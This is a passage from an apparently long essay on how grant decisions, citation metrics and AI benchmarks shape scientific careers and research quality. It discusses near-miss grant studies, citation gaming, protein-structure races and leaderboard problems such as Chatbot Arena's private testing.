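Part of the reason is that only 40% of narrow losers applied for the next Dutch grant, for mid-career scientists, compared with 59% of narrow winners. Of all narrow winners, 26% won it, compared with 10% of all narrow losers, so the success rate per applicant was about 44% for winners and 25% for losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would close roughly a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell rejected applicants how close they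 came.

British data show a similar pattern. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the Medical Research Council (MRC) with 406 unsuccessful finalists, weighting the groups to make them alike. The winners later received more research income but did not publish significantly more or gain significantly more citations. Women who won were cited more than women who did not. The researchers found no such gain among men, but they did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between the sexes.

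### Do near misses do better later?

The results in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seem to contradict the Matthew effect. The study compared junior scientists whose R01 applications between 1990 and 2005 fell just below the funding line (near misses) with those whose applications fell just above it (near winners). Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers ranked among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers, although the near winners had received an average of $1.3 million.

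The comparison includes only scientists who later applied for or received NIH money, and the near misses were more likely to drop out. The researchers estimate that one narrow rejection gave a scientist a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system for good. If the weaker scientists left, the remaining near misses would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the near winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, so they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the near misses' work.

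A later study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, gives reason to doubt this. Vincent Traag of Leiden University led it with the Research on Research Institute in London. It covers more than 109,000 applications to six funders in Canada and Europe, including Luxembourg's FNR, which helped carry it out. The team again found that near misses who reapplied had more citations than near winners who reapplied. But the difference disappeared when they counted everyone near the line, including those who didn't reapply.

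The team's simulation shows how this could happen. Suppose a funder has 100 near winners and 100 near misses, all equally able. Twenty near winners reapply, regardless of their citations, but only the ten most cited near misses do. The near misses who reapply will look much better than the near winners who do, although rejection improved nobody. Removing the ten least cited of the 20 returning winners doesn't solve the problem, because the better half of an ordinary group is still less cited than the top tenth.

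This may not fully explain the NIH result, because Wang and colleagues found the same thing when they followed everyone still publishing, instead of only those still seeking NIH money. But the later study found no such advantage over ten years at any of the funders it examined. One of its peer reviewers also pointed out that even the five-year result seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. The evidence that rejection makes scientists better is therefore weak.

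The Matthew effect held up better, though it was smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers later won another grant, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. A statistical model of all the applicants, which tries to adjust for their quality, gives clearer results. It estimates that a typical early winner had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for a similar loser. The model gave no evidence that reviewers favoured earlier winners.

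The two effects can therefore occur together. Winners keep applying, while rejected scientists tend to give up unless their work is attracting attention. A funder that looks only at applicants who return will see successful winners and the unusually strong scientists who persisted after rejection, but will miss the capable ones who left after a decision that could easily have gone the other way. It may also mistake a record of past grants for evidence of talent.

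### Small teams and the disruption index

Another argument for small awards is that small groups do more original work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams tended to introduce new directions, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same person's work in teams of different sizes.

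They measured originality with the disruption index, which depends on whether later authors cite a paper together with the work it built on. Suppose 12 later papers cite a chemist's article or its references. Six cite only her article, two cite both her article and at least one of its references, and four cite only the references. The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total:

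(6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33

The score is 1 if everyone who cites the article cites it without the earlier work, as if the article had replaced it, and −1 if everyone cites both.

Now suppose the database has lost the article's reference list. The two papers that cited both now appear to cite only the article, and the four that cited only the references drop out of the calculation. The score becomes 8 / 8, or 1, the highest possible. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that records with missing references explain a widely reported fall in disruption since the 1940s. The researchers who reported the fall dispute this.

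The same fault could make small teams look more original than they are if papers with one or two authors lack recorded references more often, as editorials and short notes may. Comparing one person's papers with each other does not fix this, because a scientist might write an editorial alone and an experimental paper with ten colleagues. Long reference lists also lower the score, since a later author is more likely to cite at least one item on a long list. If large teams write longer lists, they will seem less disruptive even when their ideas are just as new.

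Even a perfect index would provide little evidence about the size of grants, because a team here means the people listed as authors on one paper. A professor with $2 million a year can run ten two-person projects, and ten professors with small grants can write one paper together.

### Famous small laboratories

Supporters of small groups often point to the MRC's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. More than a dozen scientists have won Nobel Prizes for work done there, many of them in small groups that shared equipment. Max Perutz began studying the structure of haemoglobin in 1937 and did not have a three-dimensional picture of the molecule until 1959. The MRC supported him from 1947, when it could not know whether he would succeed.

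Although the groups were small, the MRC gave the laboratory that housed them steady support for decades, so this was not an example of spreading money thinly. The MRC had also chosen exceptional people just as X-ray methods were becoming powerful enough to reveal the structure of large molecules. We cannot tell from this history which of these factors mattered most, or whether the same groups would have done as well on separate small grants.

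Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is a similar case. A small group invented the transistor there in 1947, inside an organisation that had thousands of employees and was funded by a near-monopoly. Bell Labs also had expensive failures, which people talk about much less often than the transistor. For example, it spent years developing hollow metal pipes to carry long-distance calls, but optical fibre made them obsolete.

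Venture Research comes closer to a test of small awards, because BP gave modest sums to 37 separate groups. Braben claims that these groups made at least 14 discoveries. If each discovery came from a different group, up to 23 groups made none, which would still be an excellent record if his count is right.

Success stories can mislead even when they are all true. Suppose 1% of 1,000 small groups and 5% of 100 large groups make a great discovery. Someone who reads only about the ten small groups and five large ones that succeeded might think small groups are more likely to succeed, when a large group is five times as likely to. Small groups could still be the better investment. If a large group costs ten times as much as a small one, both sets cost the same, and the small groups made twice as many discoveries. To compare the two, a historian would need to know the cost and results of all 1,100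 groups, including the 1,085 that made no great discovery.

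## How citation counts change what scientists study

A funder comparing a thousand laboratories needs some measure of their results, and counts of papers and citations are the easiest to collect. These counts can mislead the funder. Some scientists score well by luck, others neglect valuable work because it would not raise their score, and a few raise their score without doing better research.

### High scorers are partly lucky

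Citation scores contain noise, just as reviewers' scores do. For example, a popular review article may happen to mention one scientist's paper and not another's. If quality and noise have equal variance, the score's reliability is 0.5, so a funder should expect a scientist who scores 3 points above average to be only 1.5 points above average in quality, with the other 1.5 points due to luck.

A scientist with a high score is a better choice than one with an average score. But the gap between score and quality grows with the score, so a funder that picks only the top scorers will overestimate them the most. This happens even if no scientist knows about the metric or tries to do well on it. Nintil's lucky fund managers are another example.

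Some of the noise in citation counts isn't random. A famous scientist's papers may attract extra citations year after year because of the Matthew effect, so collecting more data about her will not remove the error.

### When effort follows the score

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks make people work harder at them, partly by taking time from the unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may be better off paying a fixed salary.

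Suppose a scientist divides 40 hours a week between writing papers and checking her results. Both have diminishing returns, so let the value of each be the square root of the hours she spends on it. If she cares equally about the two, she spends 20 hours on each, for a total value of 4.47 + 4.47 = 8.94.

Her university then starts to reward publications, and she comes to care three times as much about papers as about checking. Given that preference, her best split is 36 hours on papers and 4 on checking. The value of her papers rises by 34%, from 4.47 to 6, so an administrator who looked only at papers would think the policy had worked. But the value of her checking falls to 2, and the total value of her work falls by 11%, to 8.

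### Did paying for papers harm Australian research?

Australia seemed to provide a real example. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that in the mid-1990s the government first distributed research money to universities by a formula that included the number of publications. Many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, that had earned it.

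Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles and the works they cite, had grown by 25% in a decade. But between 1988 and 1993, the country fell from sixth to tenth in a ranking of 11 countries by citation impact. She concluded that universities were responding to a system that paid for papers with little regard for their quality.

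Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of research and the quality of its research both rose after the funding changed. They argued that paying for output, if it affected quality at all, improved it.

The two sides disagree partly about timing. Australia fell in the ranking before the formula first paid out money in the mid-1990s. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, a report on Butler's work, dates the fall to the second half of the 1980s. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and began to respond before they took effect. This is plausible, but if a policy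 can have effects several years before it starts, almost any decline from that period could be blamed on it.

They also disagree about what counts as a decline. Butler pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals, but that their output in low-impact journals had grown faster. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers that receive 10 citations each and 100 that receive 2 each, an average of 6. If it later publishes 120 of the first kind and 200 of the second, its total citations rise from 1,200 to 1,600, but the average falls to 5. Researchers could call this progress or decline, depending on whether they look at the total or the average. This does not fully explain the disagreement, however, because van den Besselaar and his co-authors say that Australia's average impact rose too.

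Later studies have not settled the matter. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) found that regions with more publications per researcher published a smaller share of them in the top quarter of journals, which partly supports Butler. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, describes a comparison with Norway, which also began paying universities for publications but saw no fall in impact. Norway gave more credit for some publications than for others, so its universities may have had less reason to produce weak papers.

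All of this evidence is correlational. Countries change many policies at once, and a country can fall in a ranking simply because others improve. The Australian case therefore does not show that paying for papers lowers their quality, although many people have cited it as if it did.

### Racing to solve proteins

Structural biology provides better evidence because it has measures of quality that do not depend on citations or journals. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. Each entry has technical scores, such as its resolution, which measures the finest detail the experiment could distinguish.

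*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to study competition. A team that spends longer on a protein can produce a better structure, but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first and take most of the credit. Important proteins should attract more competing teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

Hill and Stein measured each protein structure's importance by predicting its citations from facts researchers could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality.

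Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results, but such controls are never complete, so they also looked at structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the low quality, the quality of their structures should have fallen as much with importance as it did for other scientists, but it fell less.

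Finally, the researchers ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Scientists who believed they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. As in Myers and Tham's survey, the random variation shows cause and effect, but only for what scientists say they would do. The database evidence describes real behaviour, but the genomics groups may differ from other laboratories in more than their interest in publishing. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a fairly strong case that racing lowers quality.

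Other teams eventually redid many of the poor structures, so science recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty about the cost of each experiment.

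These scientists were competing to be first, which is not quite the same as competing for citations, but they did their worst work on the proteins that promised the most citations. Losing a race may also matter less than scientists fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, an earlier study by Hill and Stein (2023), found that teams that lost a race received less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

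### How careless methods can spread without cheating

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that research can get worse even if every scientist is honest and nobody changes their behaviour to suit the incentives. Laboratories that publish more get more money and train more students, who then use the same methods in their own laboratories. Careless methods will therefore spread if they produce more papers.

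Their computer model has 100 laboratories. Each one tests hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and publishes a new result only if it is positive. At first, each laboratory detects 80% of the true hypotheses it tests and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. Taking less care saves time but produces more false positives. The table uses the model's formulas to show what three laboratories would each produce from 100 opportunities to start a study. The three detect true hypotheses equally well but take different amounts of care.

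| Level of care | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 (minimum) | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In the simulation, the least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many findings as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, but readers can't easily tell them from the false ones. Old laboratories close, and new ones copy the methods of successful survivors with small random changes. Over time, average care falls and the share of false findings rises. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it, even though the original laboratory loses 100 times as much from a failed replication as it gains from publishing a new finding.

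A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not that real laboratories behave this way. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences. Between 1960 and 2011, average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it did not improve despite decades of warnings from statisticians. This fits the model, but the expense of large studies could also explain it.

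Whether careful work survives the pressure to publish depends on how the model rewards care. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories spend effort on theory to choose better hypotheses to test. In their main example, careless laboratories test hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, and the most careful can raise this to almost 25%. Careful work can then survive, because a laboratory that cuts back slightly on effort tests more false hypotheses but still correctly rejects most of them, so it has fewer positive results to publish.

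Simply giving every laboratory hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true did not have this effect, because careful laboratories then had no advantage. A field that started with low enough standards would also still end up at the careless outcome. A funder that wants better methods should therefore look for ways to make careful scientists more likely to publish, such as journals that accept well-designed studies whatever their results.

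### Citations arrive late for new ideas

Citation counts may also influence which subjects scientists choose. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed more than a million articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of the articles cited a new pair. The researchers labelled the top 1% in each field highly novel.

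Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so nearly all highly novel papers still fall short. Their citation counts also varied more. Trying something new therefore gives a scientist a better chance of a very highly cited paper, but makes the number of citations harder to predict.

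In their first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. As with HHMI's awards, a funder that counts citations after two or three years could rate its most original scientists as its weakest.

Judging papers by journal impact factor also puts novel work at a disadvantage. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of journals that published comparable ordinary papers. Novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own, so a committee of specialists may overlook them too.

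These are correlations between papers, although the researchers adjusted for field, number of authors and number of references. An unusual mix of journals is only a rough sign of originality. Even if novelty doesn't cause the delay, a citation count taken too early will undervalue such papers.

### Do scientists play safe?

If original work takes longer to attract citations, scientists who depend on citations might avoid it. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied the research choices of biomedical scientists. They used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two whenever an article mentioned both. A later article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals or introduce a new chemical.

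Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in the literature were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 at the start and 188 to 1 at the end. Most pairs of chemicals probably have no interesting connection, but the researchers still think scientists missed many opportunities.

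Riskier articles received more citations on average. The table shows the chance of success a risky project would need to receive as many citations, on average, as a safe one, assuming that safe projects lead to a publication 90% of the time.

| Type of project | Average citations if published | Chance of publication needed to match a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 90% |
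| Makes a new link | 11.00 | 69% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed often enough to make up for the failures, so they conclude that a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should usually choose safe projects. But they could not observe failed projects, so they do not know the true success rates. Their study describes what scientists do and does not show that citation counts caused it. Scientists may also repeat known work because it is cheaper and easier, and builds on skills their laboratory already has.

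Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and links more often than typical scientists. The hope of winning a prize may encourage some scientists to take risks, or juries may just prefer original work. NIH also seems reluctant to renew risky grants, which would discourage risk even if nobody counted citations.

### Italy's citation thresholds

Scientists can also raise their citation counts without changing their research. Italy gave them a strong reason to do so in 2011, when it announced rules requiring anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to qualify first in a national assessment. In the sciences and engineering, the assessment used three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index. Before a committee would consider them, candidates generally had to beat the median for people who already held the rank on at least two of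 the three. The citation counts included candidates' citations of their own work.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effects in national citation data. Counting self-citations would miss clubs of scientists who cite one another, so they measured "inwardness", the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 300 come from papers with an author in Italy, Italy's inwardness is 30%.

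The researchers compared Italy with ten other wealthy countries.

| Period | Rise in Italy (percentage points) | Average rise in the other ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2008 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2008 to 2016 | 8.29 | 3.55 |

In the second period, Italy's inwardness rose more than any other country's, both overall and in 23 of 27 research fields. International collaboration can raise inwardness, because a paper by French and Italian authors counts for both countries, but Italy had no unusual increase in collaboration. Baccini and colleagues could not directly rule out that Italian scientists had moved into narrower specialities, but they thought it unlikely that this happened in so many fields at once, and only in Italy.

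The rise began around 2010, slightly before the new rules, but the rules could still have contributed to it because the data assign each citation to the year of the paper that receives it. If a scientist responded to the rules in 2012 by citing her own paper from 2009, the citation would appear under 2009.

The national data show only that citations changed at the same time as the rules. But Baccini and colleagues also describe a study of individual scientists by Seeber and others, which found that those who needed to meet the thresholds significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. That increase is harder to explain without the rules. The claim remains disputed. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) rejects it and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research.

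Both could have happened, since a scientist can do better work and also cite herself more. But the Italian case casts doubt on the common remedy of using several metrics so that no single one becomes a target. Citing one's own papers raises both the citation count and the h-index, so a candidate could improve two of the three metrics at once.

### Buying citations

Some people pay for citations instead of citing themselves. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a scientist and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under his name. The papers cited only one another and other papers by him, some of which did not exist. The researchers posted them on websites that host papers before peer review. Google Scholar, a free search engine that also counts citations, credited him with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which made him its 36th most cited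 researcher on fake news.

Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas had already exposed this weakness a decade earlier in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), where they used false papers to inflate citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues then went further and bought 50 citations from a company that advertised a citation-boosting service. The citations appeared in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. The same papers also seem to contain citations bought by other customers.

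This shows that anyone can buy citations, but not how many scientists do. The researchers also examined five real scientists whose profiles looked suspicious. Ten papers had each cited one of these scientists exactly 45 times. Of the 50 papers they checked, 18 listed the suspicious scientist's work in their references but never mentioned it in the main text. The researchers had picked these extreme cases from 1.6 million profiles, so the findings can't be generalised to typical scientists.

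To find such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose an index similar to the h-index. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. If two scientists each have 400 citations, one cited 20 times in each of 20 papers scores 20, while one cited once in each of 400 papers scores 1. A high score can have an innocent explanation, since a pioneer's work may deserve many mentions in one paper. If universities began to use the index, sellers could avoid detection by spreading the citations they sold across more papers.

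### What citation data made visible

Citation counts have many problems, but dropping them would not remove the biases committees had before the counts were available. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) studied what happened when the Science Citation Index first let people look up how often other scientists had cited someone.

The first edition of the Science Citation Index, published in 1963, covered citations made in 613 journals in 1961. The index didn't cover citations from 1962 or 1963, then came out every year from 1964. Suppose two chemists each published a paper in 1957, and an article in *Nature* cited the first in 1961 and the second in 1962. A hiring committee could find the first citation in the index but not the second. Modern databases include both, so Hager and colleagues could compare the effects of visible and invisible citations.

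In 1969, scientists who ranked 10 percentiles higher on visible citations worked in departments that ranked 2.5 percentiles higher. For invisible citations, the difference was only 0.6 percentiles. Visible citations also made scientists more likely to win promotion and NSF grants, while invisible ones had no effect on promotion. Which citations the index covered was close to random, so this is good evidence that the data themselves changed careers. The journals' quality does not explain the result, because citations from indexed journals in years the index skipped mattered about as little as other invisible citations.

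Highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments, whom the researchers call "hidden stars", benefited most. They tended to have PhDs from less prestigious universities and were more likely to be women. The index helped scientists move up only to departments that were far away or whose members had not cited them before, presumably because nearby departments already knew who was good. When citation counts were unavailable, personal connections helped scientists move up.

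Women and members of ethnic and religious minorities did not benefit more from the index than other scientists on average, and those who were already stars benefited only slightly more. Scientists with fewer visible citations were also more likely to leave academia. Some had fewer only because other researchers had cited them in 1962 instead of 1961. The index helped universities find overlooked talent, but it also led them to reward scientists for lucky timing.

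The study measured careers, so it does not show that science improved when the hidden stars moved. It also covers the years just after the index appeared, before scientists had much time to learn how to exploit it, so citation counts may have been more informative then than they are now.

### Universities are easier to score than people

Citation counts are more reliable for large groups than for individuals, because individual luck tends to cancel out. In the example at the start of this section, half the variance in individual scores was noise. Averaging the scores of 50 scientists in a department cuts the variance of the noise to a fiftieth. Even if the variance in true quality between departments were only a fifth of that between individuals, real differences would account for about 91% of the variance in departments' average scores.

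In the Australian debate, Van den Besselaar and his co-authors likewise called citations a fairly valid guide to quality for teams, universities and countries. In a 2019 study of Britain's national research assessment, Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman compared citations with peer reviewers' judgements of whole institutions and concluded that the two agreed quite well in physics, clinical medicine and public health. A government could therefore avoid a lot of reviewing in those fields by using citations to divide money among universities.

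The advantage of averaging across a group disappears if universities then apply the same formula to each scientist, as many did in Australia. Averaging also does not remove errors that everyone in a group shares. If all 50 members of a department cite one another more often, the department's average rises as much as each member's score. Comparisons between fields have the same problem, since a mathematician usually receives fewer citations than a biologist for work of equal quality.

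### Reforming research assessment

Two international agreements aim to reduce the use of metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks funders and universities not to judge scientists or their papers by journal impact factors. The 2022 agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further. CoARA's members, most of them European, promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, to use numbers only as support, and to stop using impact factors and the h-index inappropriately.

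The most visible changes so far are in procedures. Some funders now ask applicants to describe a few important contributions instead of listing every paper. The French research organisation CNRS announced in 2025 that it would cancel its access to Web of Science, the commercial successor to the Science Citation Index, from January 2026. CoARA's earliest members have until the end of 2027 to complete one round of reviewing and revising how they assess research, so 2026 is too early to judge the results.

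Signing an agreement does not ensure that committees stop using citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at ten leading American and British universities in May 2023, ten years after DORA. Most respondents still considered citation counts when they assessed candidates, and more than 60% of these used Google Scholar as their main source. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people answered, so the true share could be quite different.

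The two agreements would also solve different problems. Dropping impact factors should help novel papers, which tend to appear in less prominent journals, but it would not address citations that accumulate slowly, self-citation or the rush to publish first. Relying on expert judgement would make gaming less rewarding, but it could once again favour researchers who know the right people. Baccini and colleagues warn that numbers can dominate a system that officially combines them with expert judgement, as they believe happened in Italy.

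A funder could test this by showing citation counts to some review panels, chosen at random, hiding them from the others, and comparing whom the panels picked. If the panels without the counts chose more applicants from famous universities, the funder would know that those panels were missing some of the hidden stars.

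## How benchmarks steer machine learning and AI safety research

A benchmark can score a new AI system within hours, whereas a paper takes years to collect citations. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from examples, beating the best existing score became almost necessary for publication at the main conferences, though not sufficient, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024).

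### From funding people to running contests

In AI, benchmarks began as a replacement for person-based funding. Koch and Peterson attribute the motto "Fund people, not projects!" to Licklider, whose agency (now DARPA) gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million in 1963. For the next three decades, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received annual grants of two to three million dollars with few conditions. By the 1980s, some of the agency's programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. A history that DARPA commissioned says they relied on how confident or nervous researchers looked when presenting. Much of the funding ended in the late 1980s, when AI systems failed to do what their makers had promised.

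In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team would write a program to transcribe new recordings, and the agency would count the words it got right. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon system that followed hand-written rules. Five more teams entered the next year, and the statistical approach won easily, although linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering".

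This was a directed programme, in which DARPA chose the problem and divided it into tasks. Because DARPA judged results by a metric, it no longer had to decide which theory of language was right.

### The benchmark cycle

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a typical benchmark: a problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, a system learns from 60,000 images of handwritten digits and is scored on the share of 10,000 other images it identifies correctly.

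Most benchmarks go through the same cycle. At first, even the best systems score badly, so researchers can easily show improvement. Teams then climb the leaderboard, usually by taking the leading method and changing part of it. Eventually the benchmark saturates, and the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Suppose the leaders all answer about 97% of 1,000 questions correctly. The luck of which questions are in the test typically moves each score by about half a percentage point, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that one system is better. Researchers then release a harder benchmark, and the cycle repeats. For example, researchers introduced Fashion-MNIST, which uses pictures of clothing, because MNIST had become too easy and too common.

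Saturation makes it harder to compare systems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and had to set four benchmarks aside because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

The cycle concentrates research because a benchmark becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose a researcher invents a way to recognise faces from very few examples. If she builds her own test, she must also run every rival method on it before readers can judge her result. On an established benchmark, the rivals' scores are already public. Building a good dataset is also expensive, and researchers usually get less credit for it than for a new method.

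Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this concentration in papers from 2015 to 2020, grouped by task, such as face recognition or translation. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median for a task in 2020 was about 0.60, which is what a task would have if its five datasets were used 58, 20, 10, 7 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years. The rise was weaker in language research.

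Many of the popular datasets were made for other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Across all tasks, datasets introduced by researchers at just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the study. Koch and colleagues think this may give a few companies, governments and universities a large influence over which questions researchers study, though they did not test this. They also see good reasons for some concentration. Researchers need to use a benchmark repeatedly to find out whether it works, and only a few organisations can afford to collect some kinds of data, such as recordings from self-driving cars.

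### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers worked on several families of methods, none of which was clearly the best. That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them make it far larger. The old network had about 10,000 parameters, the numbers a system adjusts as it learns, and AlexNet had 60 million. From 2013, papers on large neural networks, or deep learning, multiplied, while the number on other methods stayed roughly flat.

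Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and partly blame benchmarks. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest approach is to make a small improvement to the current leader. Deep learning made such improvements especially reliable, because larger networks trained on more data kept scoring higher. Leaderboards rewarded accuracy but not other qualities, such as low electricity use or answers that people could explain. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch's view that the harms have also included breaches of privacy and copyright.

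It is hard to say how much of this the benchmarks caused. Researchers may have switched to deep learning because it was better, which they would probably have noticed without a leaderboard. Koch and Peterson also give other causes, including cheaper computing and spending by large technology companies. They estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government.

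Benchmarks have also helped unpopular ideas in two cases. Linguists looked down on statistical speech recognition until it won in 1987, and neural networks had fallen out of favour before AlexNet. A contest can overturn expert opinion quickly because it does not matter who enters or what reviewers think of the method. But the method has to win soon, because an idea that needs five years to match the leader gets no reward in the meantime. Manso's model predicts a similar problem for a scientist whose funding stops after a bad first year.

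Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set the agenda, and largely because they did. This is a serious counterexample to the view that science advances fastest when scientists choose their own topics, but it comes from a field that could score its results cheaply and immediately, which most sciences cannot do.

### Do the rankings survive a new test?

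Statistics textbooks recommend using test data only once, because researchers who try hundreds of methods on the same questions will find some that do well by chance. Machine-learning researchers ignored this advice and put their test sets online for everyone to use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says the resulting benchmarks worked even though they shouldn't have.

The best-known check is the 2019 paper *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test typically corresponded to more than one point on the new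 test.

The newest models kept their lead on the new images, though they should have lost most of it if years of competition had merely taught researchers the quirks of the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. The scores therefore predicted accuracy on other pictures poorly, but they ranked the models well, which is mainly what a researcher needs when choosing between methods.

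This evidence is about image classifiers before 2019. Language models learn from much of the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Even before such models became common, rankings were not always stable. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, cites studies in which which method won depended more on the choice of test set than on the method. Recht's new tests could not have detected this because they copied the old ones.

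### The best of 27

Like citation counts, benchmarks can mislead through luck, neglect of whatever they do not measure, and gaming. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and became the most influential chatbot leaderboard, had all three problems. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.

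Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard site Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

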